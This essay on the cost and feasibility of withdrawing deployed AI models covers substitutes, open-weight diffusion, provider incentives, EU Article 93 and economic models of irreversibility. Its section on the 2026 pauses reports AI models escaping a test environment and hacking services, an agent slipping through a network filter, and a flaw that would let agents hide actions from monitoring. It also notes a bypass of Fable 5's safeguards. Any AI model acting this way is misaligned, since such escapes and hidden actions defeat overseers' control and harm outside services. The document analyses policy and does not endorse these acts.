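Because OpenAI reversed its decision, Cursor's case doesn't show how much a cutoff would have cost. Some developers may have moved during the 96 days between the notice and the new agreement, but neither company has published figures. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the research firm IDC, attributes a competitive motive to the planned cutoff, arguing that it would have strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic likewise sells Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf. A business built on a competitor's model therefore faces a risk of losing access that an ordinary customer doesn't, even when the model is safe.

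### When the capability itself is dangerous

Substitutes made all of these withdrawals less painful, but they would also help anyone who wanted to misuse a model. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can guide a beginner through breaking into a hospital's computers, and withdraws it the same day. The hospital's programmers can switch to a rival's model, but so can the attacker, if that model is just as capable and no better protected.

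The rival could still withdraw its model or watch for suspicious requests, but nobody can do either for every copy of an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may therefore soon exist in open-weight copies that nobody can recall.

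Withdrawing a model delays attackers only until they can get the same capability elsewhere. If a developer finds the danger one month after release and no rival has the capability yet, withdrawal might keep it from attackers for another three months, which could be long enough for hospitals to repair their software. If the developer finds the danger after five months, open-weight copies may already be available, and withdrawal achieves much less.

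Four months is an average for general ability, however, and a particular dangerous skill could take more or less time to spread. The estimate is also based only on what open-weight developers have released so far, and after a serious warning they might decide not to publish a model they knew to be dangerous.

Governments would also keep some control over a model after its parameters became public. Most people who use a large open-weight model rent access to it, because running it takes expensive hardware. A government could order the hosts in its country to remove the model, which would stop many casual users. But Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and that more than 20 of them served some of the same models. Attackers with money could use a host abroad or run their own copy.

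Halting a capability would also harm its legitimate users far more than withdrawing one model. If a halt on models that write code covered only closed ones, programmers and attackers alike could switch to open-weight models, but there might not be enough computing capacity. Open-weight models handled about 25% of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025, so their hosts would have needed about four times as much capacity to handle all of it.

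The cost and the benefit of withdrawing one model therefore depend on different things:

| | Comparable models are available | No comparable model is available |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is peculiar to this model | Cheap, and removes the danger | Costly, but removes the danger |
| The danger lies in the capability | Cheap, but achieves little | Costly, and buys time until others catch up |

### Dangers peculiar to one model

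Withdrawal works best against a fault that other models don't share. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was such a case, because users got a less flattering model back within days. Other cases would be a model that leaked its users' private data, or O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical model that hijacked other people's requests. Users of either would be safer with a rival's model. The prospect of customers moving to a competitor is therefore a reason to withdraw a faulty model, though it is a reasonable objection to withdrawing a model whose capability is the problem.

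A developer can try to find out which kind of danger it has by running the same tests on other companies' models. The results may be unclear, because companies sometimes train a model to imitate another model's answers (distillation), and the copy could pick up some of the original's faults. Providers that train on users' approval may also independently produce models that flatter users in similar ways.

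Anthropic could add a stricter filter to Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model. If an open-weight model has the same underlying ability, anyone who downloads it can run it without a filter.

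## Law, money and politics in the decision to withdraw

A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours, but will do so only if it chooses to or is forced to. A government can order the provider to switch off a model, and a large customer can stop its own staff from using it.

### What a provider would lose

The obvious risk of withdrawing a model is lost income. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, its API and, increasingly, advertising. In a newsletter about slowing its development of models, OpenAI wrote that tens of thousands of advertisers had joined ChatGPT in the six months since it introduced ads. Free users, who previously mostly used computing power without bringing in money, now generate ad revenue, so OpenAI has more to lose if they leave because it withdrew a model they liked.

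How much revenue a provider loses by withdrawing a model depends on where its customers go. Suppose a provider earns $100 million a month from a model and withdraws it for one month. If every customer moves to the provider's older model, which costs 40% less, the provider loses $40 million. If a fifth of them go to a rival instead, it loses $52 million that month. If that fifth never come back, it loses another $220 million over the following 11 months.

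Losing customers would therefore hurt a provider much more than the interruption would. Providers may overestimate this risk, since only 8% of the developers in Kim's study who named their new model had changed provider after a retirement. But those developers had notice of the retirement, and rivals can act quickly, as Anthropic did when OpenAI announced that it would leave Cursor.

Contracts are probably a weaker obstacle. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its promised notice for safety reasons, and a company that obeys a government order has an obvious defence if customers complain. A provider that withdraws a model before it can prove the model is dangerous has less protection and may have to offer refunds.

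Investors can give a company reasons to keep a model running or to withdraw it. Anthropic filed for a share listing in October 2026, and a company about to sell shares won't want to announce that it has switched off its main product. But it also has to tell investors about serious risks, and they can sue if it hides a known danger and the model then causes a disaster.

A pause also lets rivals advertise their own safeguards. On August 19, the day after OpenAI announced a pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its work too. Both companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and neither had stopped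 developing models.

### The pauses of 2026

In one of its pauses, OpenAI cut off access to a model built to work on a single task for a long time, after employees with early access saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that the company wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

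In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

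OpenAI said these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. But work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also paused parts of its work on Astra, then unreleased, but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's list of product changes shows that by September 9, customers could choose GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT's voice feature.

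On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, decided not to resume training that model, and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days by OpenAI's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI seems to count from the single run. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the wider decision to September 25, which would make the general pause six days long.

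Customers seem to have lost nothing they already had. OpenAI's announcement covered "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", which could include customers' use of agents, since inference means running a model. But when OpenAI announced that work had resumed, it referred to "internal inference". On October 26, according to OpenAI, it began giving paying customers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Customers did miss out on another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

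Anthropic's pauses affected some training and outside tests, and it had resumed most of this work by September 1. The table sets these pauses beside two cases in which customers really did lose a model:

| What stopped | Who decided | Did customers lose a model they were using? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of OpenAI's next models, summer | OpenAI | No | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
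| Some of Anthropic's training and outside tests | Anthropic | No | Mostly over by September 1 |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's strongest models, September | OpenAI | No | 6 to 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No | Shelved |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government | Yes | 19 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes | Permanent |

OpenAI's stated reasons for removing GPT-4o, as TechBriefly (2026) reported them, didn't include safety. As of early December 2026, no laboratory seems to have voluntarily withdrawn a widely used model because it was unsafe. The closest case is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed within days.

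### Why released models stayed on

This pattern fits the worry O'Brien and colleagues raised in 2023. OpenAI accepted costly delays to its own research, but none of its pauses took a working model away from customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of the long-running model and describing the problem in detail. But he complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond "only insofar as this presents a practical issue with currently proposed deployments".

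However, the dangers may have been in the unreleased systems. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Anthropic's incidents involved models that testers had deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case a misconfigured test gave the model internet access, so withdrawing Claude from customers wouldn't have fixed the problem.

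Mythos 5 fits this explanation less well. Selected organisations had access to it over the summer, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic doesn't seem to have withdrawn it from those organisations. But the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so its behaviour in the test may not show how it behaved for the organisations using it.

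Providers can also resist a withdrawal when hardly anyone depends on the model. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to its recall. Anthropic wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. Anthropic later named GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 as models that could find the same software flaws, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). These arguments suited Anthropic commercially, but they could still be right.

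Providers may also decide against withdrawing a model because a milder remedy is available. Anthropic claims that the filter it added to Fable 5 stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of test cases. If that is true, the company could have dealt with this weakness without a shutdown, though the figure doesn't cover techniques nobody has reported yet. A provider that expects its rivals to catch up may also see little point in withdrawing a capable model alone. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as its own.

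AI laboratories may also have missed dangers in models that people were already using. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

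No publicly known case shows whether dependence deters providers from withdrawing a model. That would take a case where a provider found a serious danger in a model that millions of people use, and no filter or patch could remove it.

### What a government would lose

A government that orders a model withdrawn loses no subscription income, but it may have to defend the order in court and answer to the firms and voters it has inconvenienced. It also needs legal authority. Italy used privacy law against ChatGPT and the United States used export controls against Fable 5, though neither law was written for switching off an AI product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the use of export controls as an escalation in how the US government restricts foreigners' access to the strongest models. Using export controls also affected how much damage the withdrawal did, because they depend on nationality,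 which Anthropic couldn't check.

The suspension hurt some people who couldn't vote against the government responsible. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said it had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to the Estonian article *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* in Arvutimaailm. He pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. More chips would help Britain run its own models, but wouldn't stop an American company from withdrawing a model that British firms already used.

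In September, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. His administration had switched off Fable 5 three months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since suspending one company's model lets its American rivals keep operating, while halting the whole industry might help China catch up. A government that fears this could find it much easier to withdraw one model than to withdraw a capability that several companies' models share.

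### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic also wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The European Union has a process meant for this in its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models with fines since August 2, 2026.

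Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching more customers, and recall as getting it back or disabling it for those who already have it. Switching off a model that people already use would therefore be closer to a recall than a withdrawal.

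A case could begin with a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand documents from the provider, and if these aren't enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can test the model itself. It may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. If the provider makes no acceptable offer, the Commission can request a recall.

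Article 93 sets no deadline for these steps. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could act quickly in an emergency, but testing a model and giving its provider a fair hearing will usually take time.

A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher, and can challenge the fine in court. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue. If a provider earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and a recall would cost it all of that, the lost revenue would exceed the largest fine after about 55 days. The loss would be smaller if customers accepted an older model, and defying the Commission would harm the provider in other ways, but the fine alone might not persuade a company to give up its most profitable model.

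As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have used Article 93 against any model. Its power to impose fines is only four months old, and providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, so it is too early to conclude that the Commission is reluctant to use Article 93.

### Suppliers that banks can't easily lose

Financial regulators worry more about the sudden failure of a supplier that many banks share than about getting a dangerous product switched off. Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Since January 2025, the rules have required any designated company to report serious incidents, test how it would cope with severe disruption and prepare for an orderly end to its service, but they don't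 require it to keep the service running indefinitely.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act similarly requires banks to have exit plans for services that support their critical functions. As a last resort, it lets national regulators make banks suspend their use of a critical supplier.

In November 2025, EU regulators named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The British Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had yet to designate any suppliers. Neither the Treasury nor the EU seems to have designated OpenAI or Anthropic since.

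A bank can buy Claude through Amazon, which EU regulators supervise, but nobody supervises Anthropic in the same way. Supervising Amazon gives the bank limited protection, because Amazon can't keep a Claude model available if Anthropic withdraws it, as happened with Fable 5.

Designating a model's developer could make a withdrawal less harmful by forcing the developer and its customers to prepare. It could also cause conflict between officials if the Commission wanted a model switched off for safety while financial regulators feared the immediate effect on banks.

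### What large customers can do

A large customer can stop using a model whenever it likes, but it has to pay for the migration and can't switch the model off for anyone else. The Pentagon needed 220 days to remove Claude, even with the government's full authority behind the order.

Large customers probably have more power to delay a withdrawal. Anthropic's largest customers, about 250 of them, together brought in at least $2.5 billion in a year, so the company has good reason to listen if several ask for more time. OpenAI let business and education customers keep some access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT for seven weeks longer than everyone else.

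A large business partner can also set off a withdrawal. The US government suspended Fable 5 after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud.

### When is a withdrawal politically infeasible?

A withdrawal can be defined as politically infeasible if the decision-maker has the legal power to act and evidence of danger, but doesn't act or reverses the decision within weeks. Without a testable definition like this, people could call any withdrawal politically impossible. A reversal should count only if the danger remains. Italy's ban on ChatGPT would therefore not count as a failure, because ChatGPT came back after four weeks as a result of OpenAI making the changes the regulator had asked for.

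| Case | Evidence of danger | What happened | Politically infeasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The regulator's own findings on privacy | Off for 4 weeks, back after changes | No |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Not OpenAI's reason for removing it | Back within days after protests | Not a test, since safety wasn't the reason |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Disputed in court | Removed after 220 days | No, but slow |
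| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Disputed by Anthropic | Off for 19 days, back with a new filter | No |
| Article 93 | None made public | No known use | Too early to tell |

None of these cases meets the definition. GPT-4o's return comes closest, and it shows that protests can reverse a withdrawal within days. But OpenAI wasn't trying to remove a danger it considered urgent, and six months later it removed the model anyway.

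The evidence is the hardest part of the test to apply. An official who fears the consequences of a withdrawal can always ask for another study, and outsiders can't tell whether the official really doubts the evidence. A rule written in advance would help. OpenAI has one for its research. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

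The same rule would be hard to follow for a product with a billion users. If there were one false alarm a month and each took a day to clear up, ChatGPT would be off for 12 days a year. OpenAI would probably demand stronger evidence before switching off ChatGPT than before stopping a training run. Stronger evidence takes longer to collect, and more people would come to rely on the product in the meantime.

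## How the cost of withdrawal grows with time

Economists have studied the trade-off between learning more and keeping a way back since the 1970s, originally for decisions about wild land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Clearing a forest for farming can't be undone, so an owner who leaves it standing keeps the choice of whether to clear it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea that keeping this choice open has a value of its own if the owner will know more later. Economists call this value quasi-option value.

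Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming, which would earn 20 this year and 180 afterwards. The forest earns nothing this year and is equally likely to be worth 300 or 40 afterwards, an average of 170. If she had to decide for good today, she would clear the land and earn 200. If she waits a year, she learns what the forest is worth. She then keeps it if it is worth 300, and otherwise clears it and earns 180. Waiting earns her 240 on average, which is 40 more than clearing at once, even though she loses a year's farming.

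Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the owner can gain from waiting even if she doesn't dislike risk, but only if she learns something in the meantime. The gain may be small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica where the gain from waiting mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right.

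The option to withdraw a hosted AI model is worth keeping open. The provider can still switch the model off after release, but over the following months its users may lose the ability to go back easily to working without it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change "practically irreversible" only if no motivated group could reverse it, however much will, knowledge and resources the group had. A product can become very costly to withdraw long before it meets that standard.

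### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may be dangerous, and if it is, a disaster eventually reveals the danger. Some of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't switch back and go on suffering the damage. A sector should adopt the new technology once

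extra output now > p × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where p is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a danger would come to light, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Otherwise some should wait. Each year without a disaster lowers p, so more sectors can adopt, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

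In one numerical example, a new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. The pace is so slow partly because a year without a disaster is only weak evidence of safety. One such year lowers the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous from 20% to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%.

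If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The published version of the paper (2024) limits this result to cases where the damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman say nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so these timelines are not recommendations. They still expect private firms to adopt AI faster than is good for society, because firms bear only part of the damage.

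Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In Gans's model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and they are more likely to notice it the more they use the technology.

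His model has two periods. Suppose an AI product brings a benefit of 100 in each, and has a 35% chance of also doing harm of 300 in each. Full use always reveals the harm by the end of the first period, and half use reveals it half the time. Without discounting the future, the choices compare like this:

| Choice in the first period | Average result over both periods |
|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 |
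| Adopt fully, and undo it if harm appears | +60 |
| Adopt fully, with no way back | −10 |
| Adopt by half with no way back, then fully if no harm appears | +10 |
| Wait for a laboratory test that finds any harm | +65 |
| Wait for a laboratory test that finds harm half the time | +30 |

This example applies Gans's rules to invented numbers. On average, the product loses 5 in the first period. If users can go back, that is a small loss for finding out whether the product is safe, and full adoption is better than waiting for a poor laboratory test. If they can't, a smaller trial is better than full adoption, and waiting for a laboratory test is better still.

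With a way back, full adoption pays as long as

p < (1 + δ) × b / (h + δ × b)

where b is the benefit, h the harm, and δ the weight given to the second period. In the example this allows a chance of harm of up to 50%, compared with 33% if nobody could learn anything. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would here recommend a product that was certain to be harmful. The payoffs in the draft lead to a plus sign.)

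The two papers therefore disagree about whether learning about AI requires using it, but they largely agree that irreversibility is a reason for caution. Even in Gans's model, an optimist about AI should adopt it more slowly if adoption is irreversible.

Both assumptions about learning fit some real cases. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. OpenAI's own tests also failed to stop the sycophantic update of April 2025. But learning from use doesn't require hundreds of millions of users. According to Anthropic, it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. A few researchers at Amazon then found the way around them that led to the suspension. This favours the policy in Gans's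 *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which recommends small-scale experiments while any damage can still be limited, rather than a pause.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who learns about some harms from a larger rollout and about others only after enough time has passed. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a technology may spread in each period and raise the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows, and it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This last property matters for withdrawal because a regulator who promises to switch off a product if it proves harmful may no longer want to once millions of people need it. But they also assume that a technology can never be scaled back, which is too pessimistic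 for hosted models.

None of these papers can show how soon a product becomes costly to withdraw. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector is as likely to be stuck with the technology after a week of use as after ten years.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula can include the effect of time. It and the numbers below are an illustration, and don't come from any study:

W(t) = U(t) × (l × d + m + k)

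W is the cost of withdrawing the product t months after release, and U is the number of users who depend on it by then. The other variables are averages per dependent user: l is the daily loss from interruption, d is the number of days until a replacement works, m is the migration cost, and k is the lasting loss. Withdrawal is worthwhile as long as the expected harm it avoids is greater than W.

Suppose 2,000 people depend on a product soon after its release. If it were withdrawn, each would lose €15 a day for 30 days, spend €40 on moving to a replacement and permanently lose something worth €10. The cost of withdrawal, W, would be €500 each, or €1 million in total. If the number of dependent users doubles every six months, W rises to €2 million after six months, €4 million after 12, €8 million after 18 and €16 million after 24. If withdrawal would avoid €16 million of expected harm, its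 net benefit is €15 million at the start, still €8 million at 18 months and zero at 24 months, so a company that checks once a year could easily notice too late.

A study that delays the decision is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose that 12 months after release there is a 40% chance that the product is dangerous, and that withdrawing it would avoid €16 million of harm if it is. Immediate withdrawal would avoid €6.4 million of harm on average and cost €4 million, a gain of €2.4 million. If a six-month study could settle the question, the company would withdraw the product only if it was dangerous, but withdrawal would by then cost €8 million. The average gain would be €3.2 million, so the study would be worthwhile. But if a quarter of the harm happened during the study, the average gain would fall to €1.6 million. If the study took a year, waiting would gain nothing.

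A faster replacement can buy a lot of time. If nearly all of the €500 came from the interruption, a replacement that worked ten times sooner would cut the cost to about €50. The number of users would then have to double another 3.3 times before withdrawal stopped paying, which takes about 20 months. The gain shrinks quickly when migration and lasting losses make up more of the cost:

| Share of the €500 due to interruption | Cost per user with a replacement ten times faster | Extra months in which withdrawal pays |
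|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | €50 | 20 |
| 90% | €95 | 14 |
| Half | €275 | 5 |
| 10% | €455 | Less than 1 |

These extra months may disappear if the replacement has the same dangerous capability.

### What happens when growth slows

The number of people who depend on a product eventually stops growing. If it stopped at 16,000 in the example, W would stay at €8 million, and withdrawal would still be worthwhile years later. If growth slowed gradually towards a ceiling of 40,000, W would reach €16 million after about 37 months instead of 24. But the cost per user can keep rising after the number of users levels off, as people let skills fade or build more software around the product. With 16,000 users, a doubling from €500 to €1,000 each would be enough to eliminate the margin.

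The six-month doubling is also an assumption. ChatGPT's weekly users did double in the six months to February 2025, but their growth has slowed since, and nobody counts how many of them *depend* on it. For generative AI as a whole, the closest measure is probably the extra time that American workers think they would need without it, which has grown from 1.4% to 2.2% of working hours since the end of 2024. At that rate, it doubles about every 28 months and would take more than nine years to grow 16 times, compared with two years if it doubled every six months. A young product can therefore become costly to withdraw much faster than the whole technology, although the technology starts from a far higher cost.

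If a product harms its users directly, doubling the number of users may also double the harm. Suppose each dependent user adds €1,000 of avoidable harm and €500 of withdrawal cost. Withdrawal then avoids more harm than it costs, however old the product is, unless the cost per user rises faster than the harm. Time matters more when the danger doesn't depend on the number of users, such as when one criminal group uses the model for an attack.

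W can also fall for a single model version. When a successor arrives, most users move to it, so fewer people lose anything when the provider retires the old version.

### Six withdrawals compared by age

Real withdrawals can show whether older products are harder to remove. For Claude at the Pentagon, the age is the time since the department began using it, on which accounts differ:

| Withdrawal | Age | Notice | Substitute | Outcome |
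|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | None | The previous version | Removed within days, little protest |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Older Claude models, rivals' models | Off for 19 days, back with a stricter filter |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | 4 months | None | Copilot for code, few rival chatbots | Off for 4 weeks, back after changes |
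| Claude at the Pentagon, February 2026 | 11 to 15 months | 6 months | Rivals' models, after approval | Removed after 220 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | None | GPT-5 | Restored to paying users within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | Newer GPT-5 models | Removed for good |

The youngest product, the sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, was easy to remove even though it had a huge audience. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. U in the formula was close to zero because hardly anyone could have come to depend on the update in three days.

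After the first few days, a model's age explains much less about how hard it is to remove. GPT-4o, the only model in the table that a company tried to remove twice, was easier to remove the second time, when it was six months older. By then fewer people probably depended on it and the replacements were better, so W had fallen.

The Pentagon took longest to remove Claude, but security approvals and the war with Iran slowed the work, so how long it had been using Claude may have had little to do with the delay.

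Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a product's age from the effects of notice, substitutes and who made the decision, which also varied. The outcomes show whether each withdrawal lasted, not how much it cost. A company can reverse an inexpensive withdrawal because customers are angry, or persist with an expensive one. The table also leaves out products that providers considered withdrawing but kept because too many people needed them. If dependence does stop withdrawals, the best examples may be decisions that companies never made public.

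### How long harms take to notice

A product's age when someone discovers the harm matters more than its age alone, because nobody withdraws a product for a danger they don't know about. The age at discovery varies enormously.

Sudden faults came to light fastest. The sycophantic update and the way around Fable 5's safeguards came to light within three days, and ChatGPT's leak of user data in less than four months. Faults in medical devices that use AI often take longer to emerge. Fewer than half of the recalls of these devices come within a year of authorisation.

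Gradual harms can take years to establish. The study of Polish endoscopists appeared more than three years after their hospitals introduced the colonoscopy software. The Stanford economists published their first estimate of the gap in young Americans' employment two or three years after it began. Neither study settled whether AI was the cause.

In the example above, someone who discovers a fault within three days can withdraw the product for little more than €1 million. After three years, withdrawal would cost €64 million, four times the harm it would avoid. Replacing the product ten times faster could extend the period in which withdrawal costs less than the harm it avoids from two years to nearly four, but only if interruption made up nearly all of the cost.

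People also need time to agree on how serious a danger is. With Fable 5, this took longer than finding the danger, because the government and Anthropic judged the same report differently. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for such findings. Anthropic would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For the most serious cases, the company promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. A common scale could prevent weeks of argument over a sudden fault, but it wouldn't help people detect a slow harm any sooner.

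Some slow harms raise the cost of withdrawal directly. If software makes doctors worse at finding growths, that is a reason to withdraw it, but they will also miss more growths in the first months without it. A hospital can check for this loss of skill early by switching the software off on some days and comparing the results.
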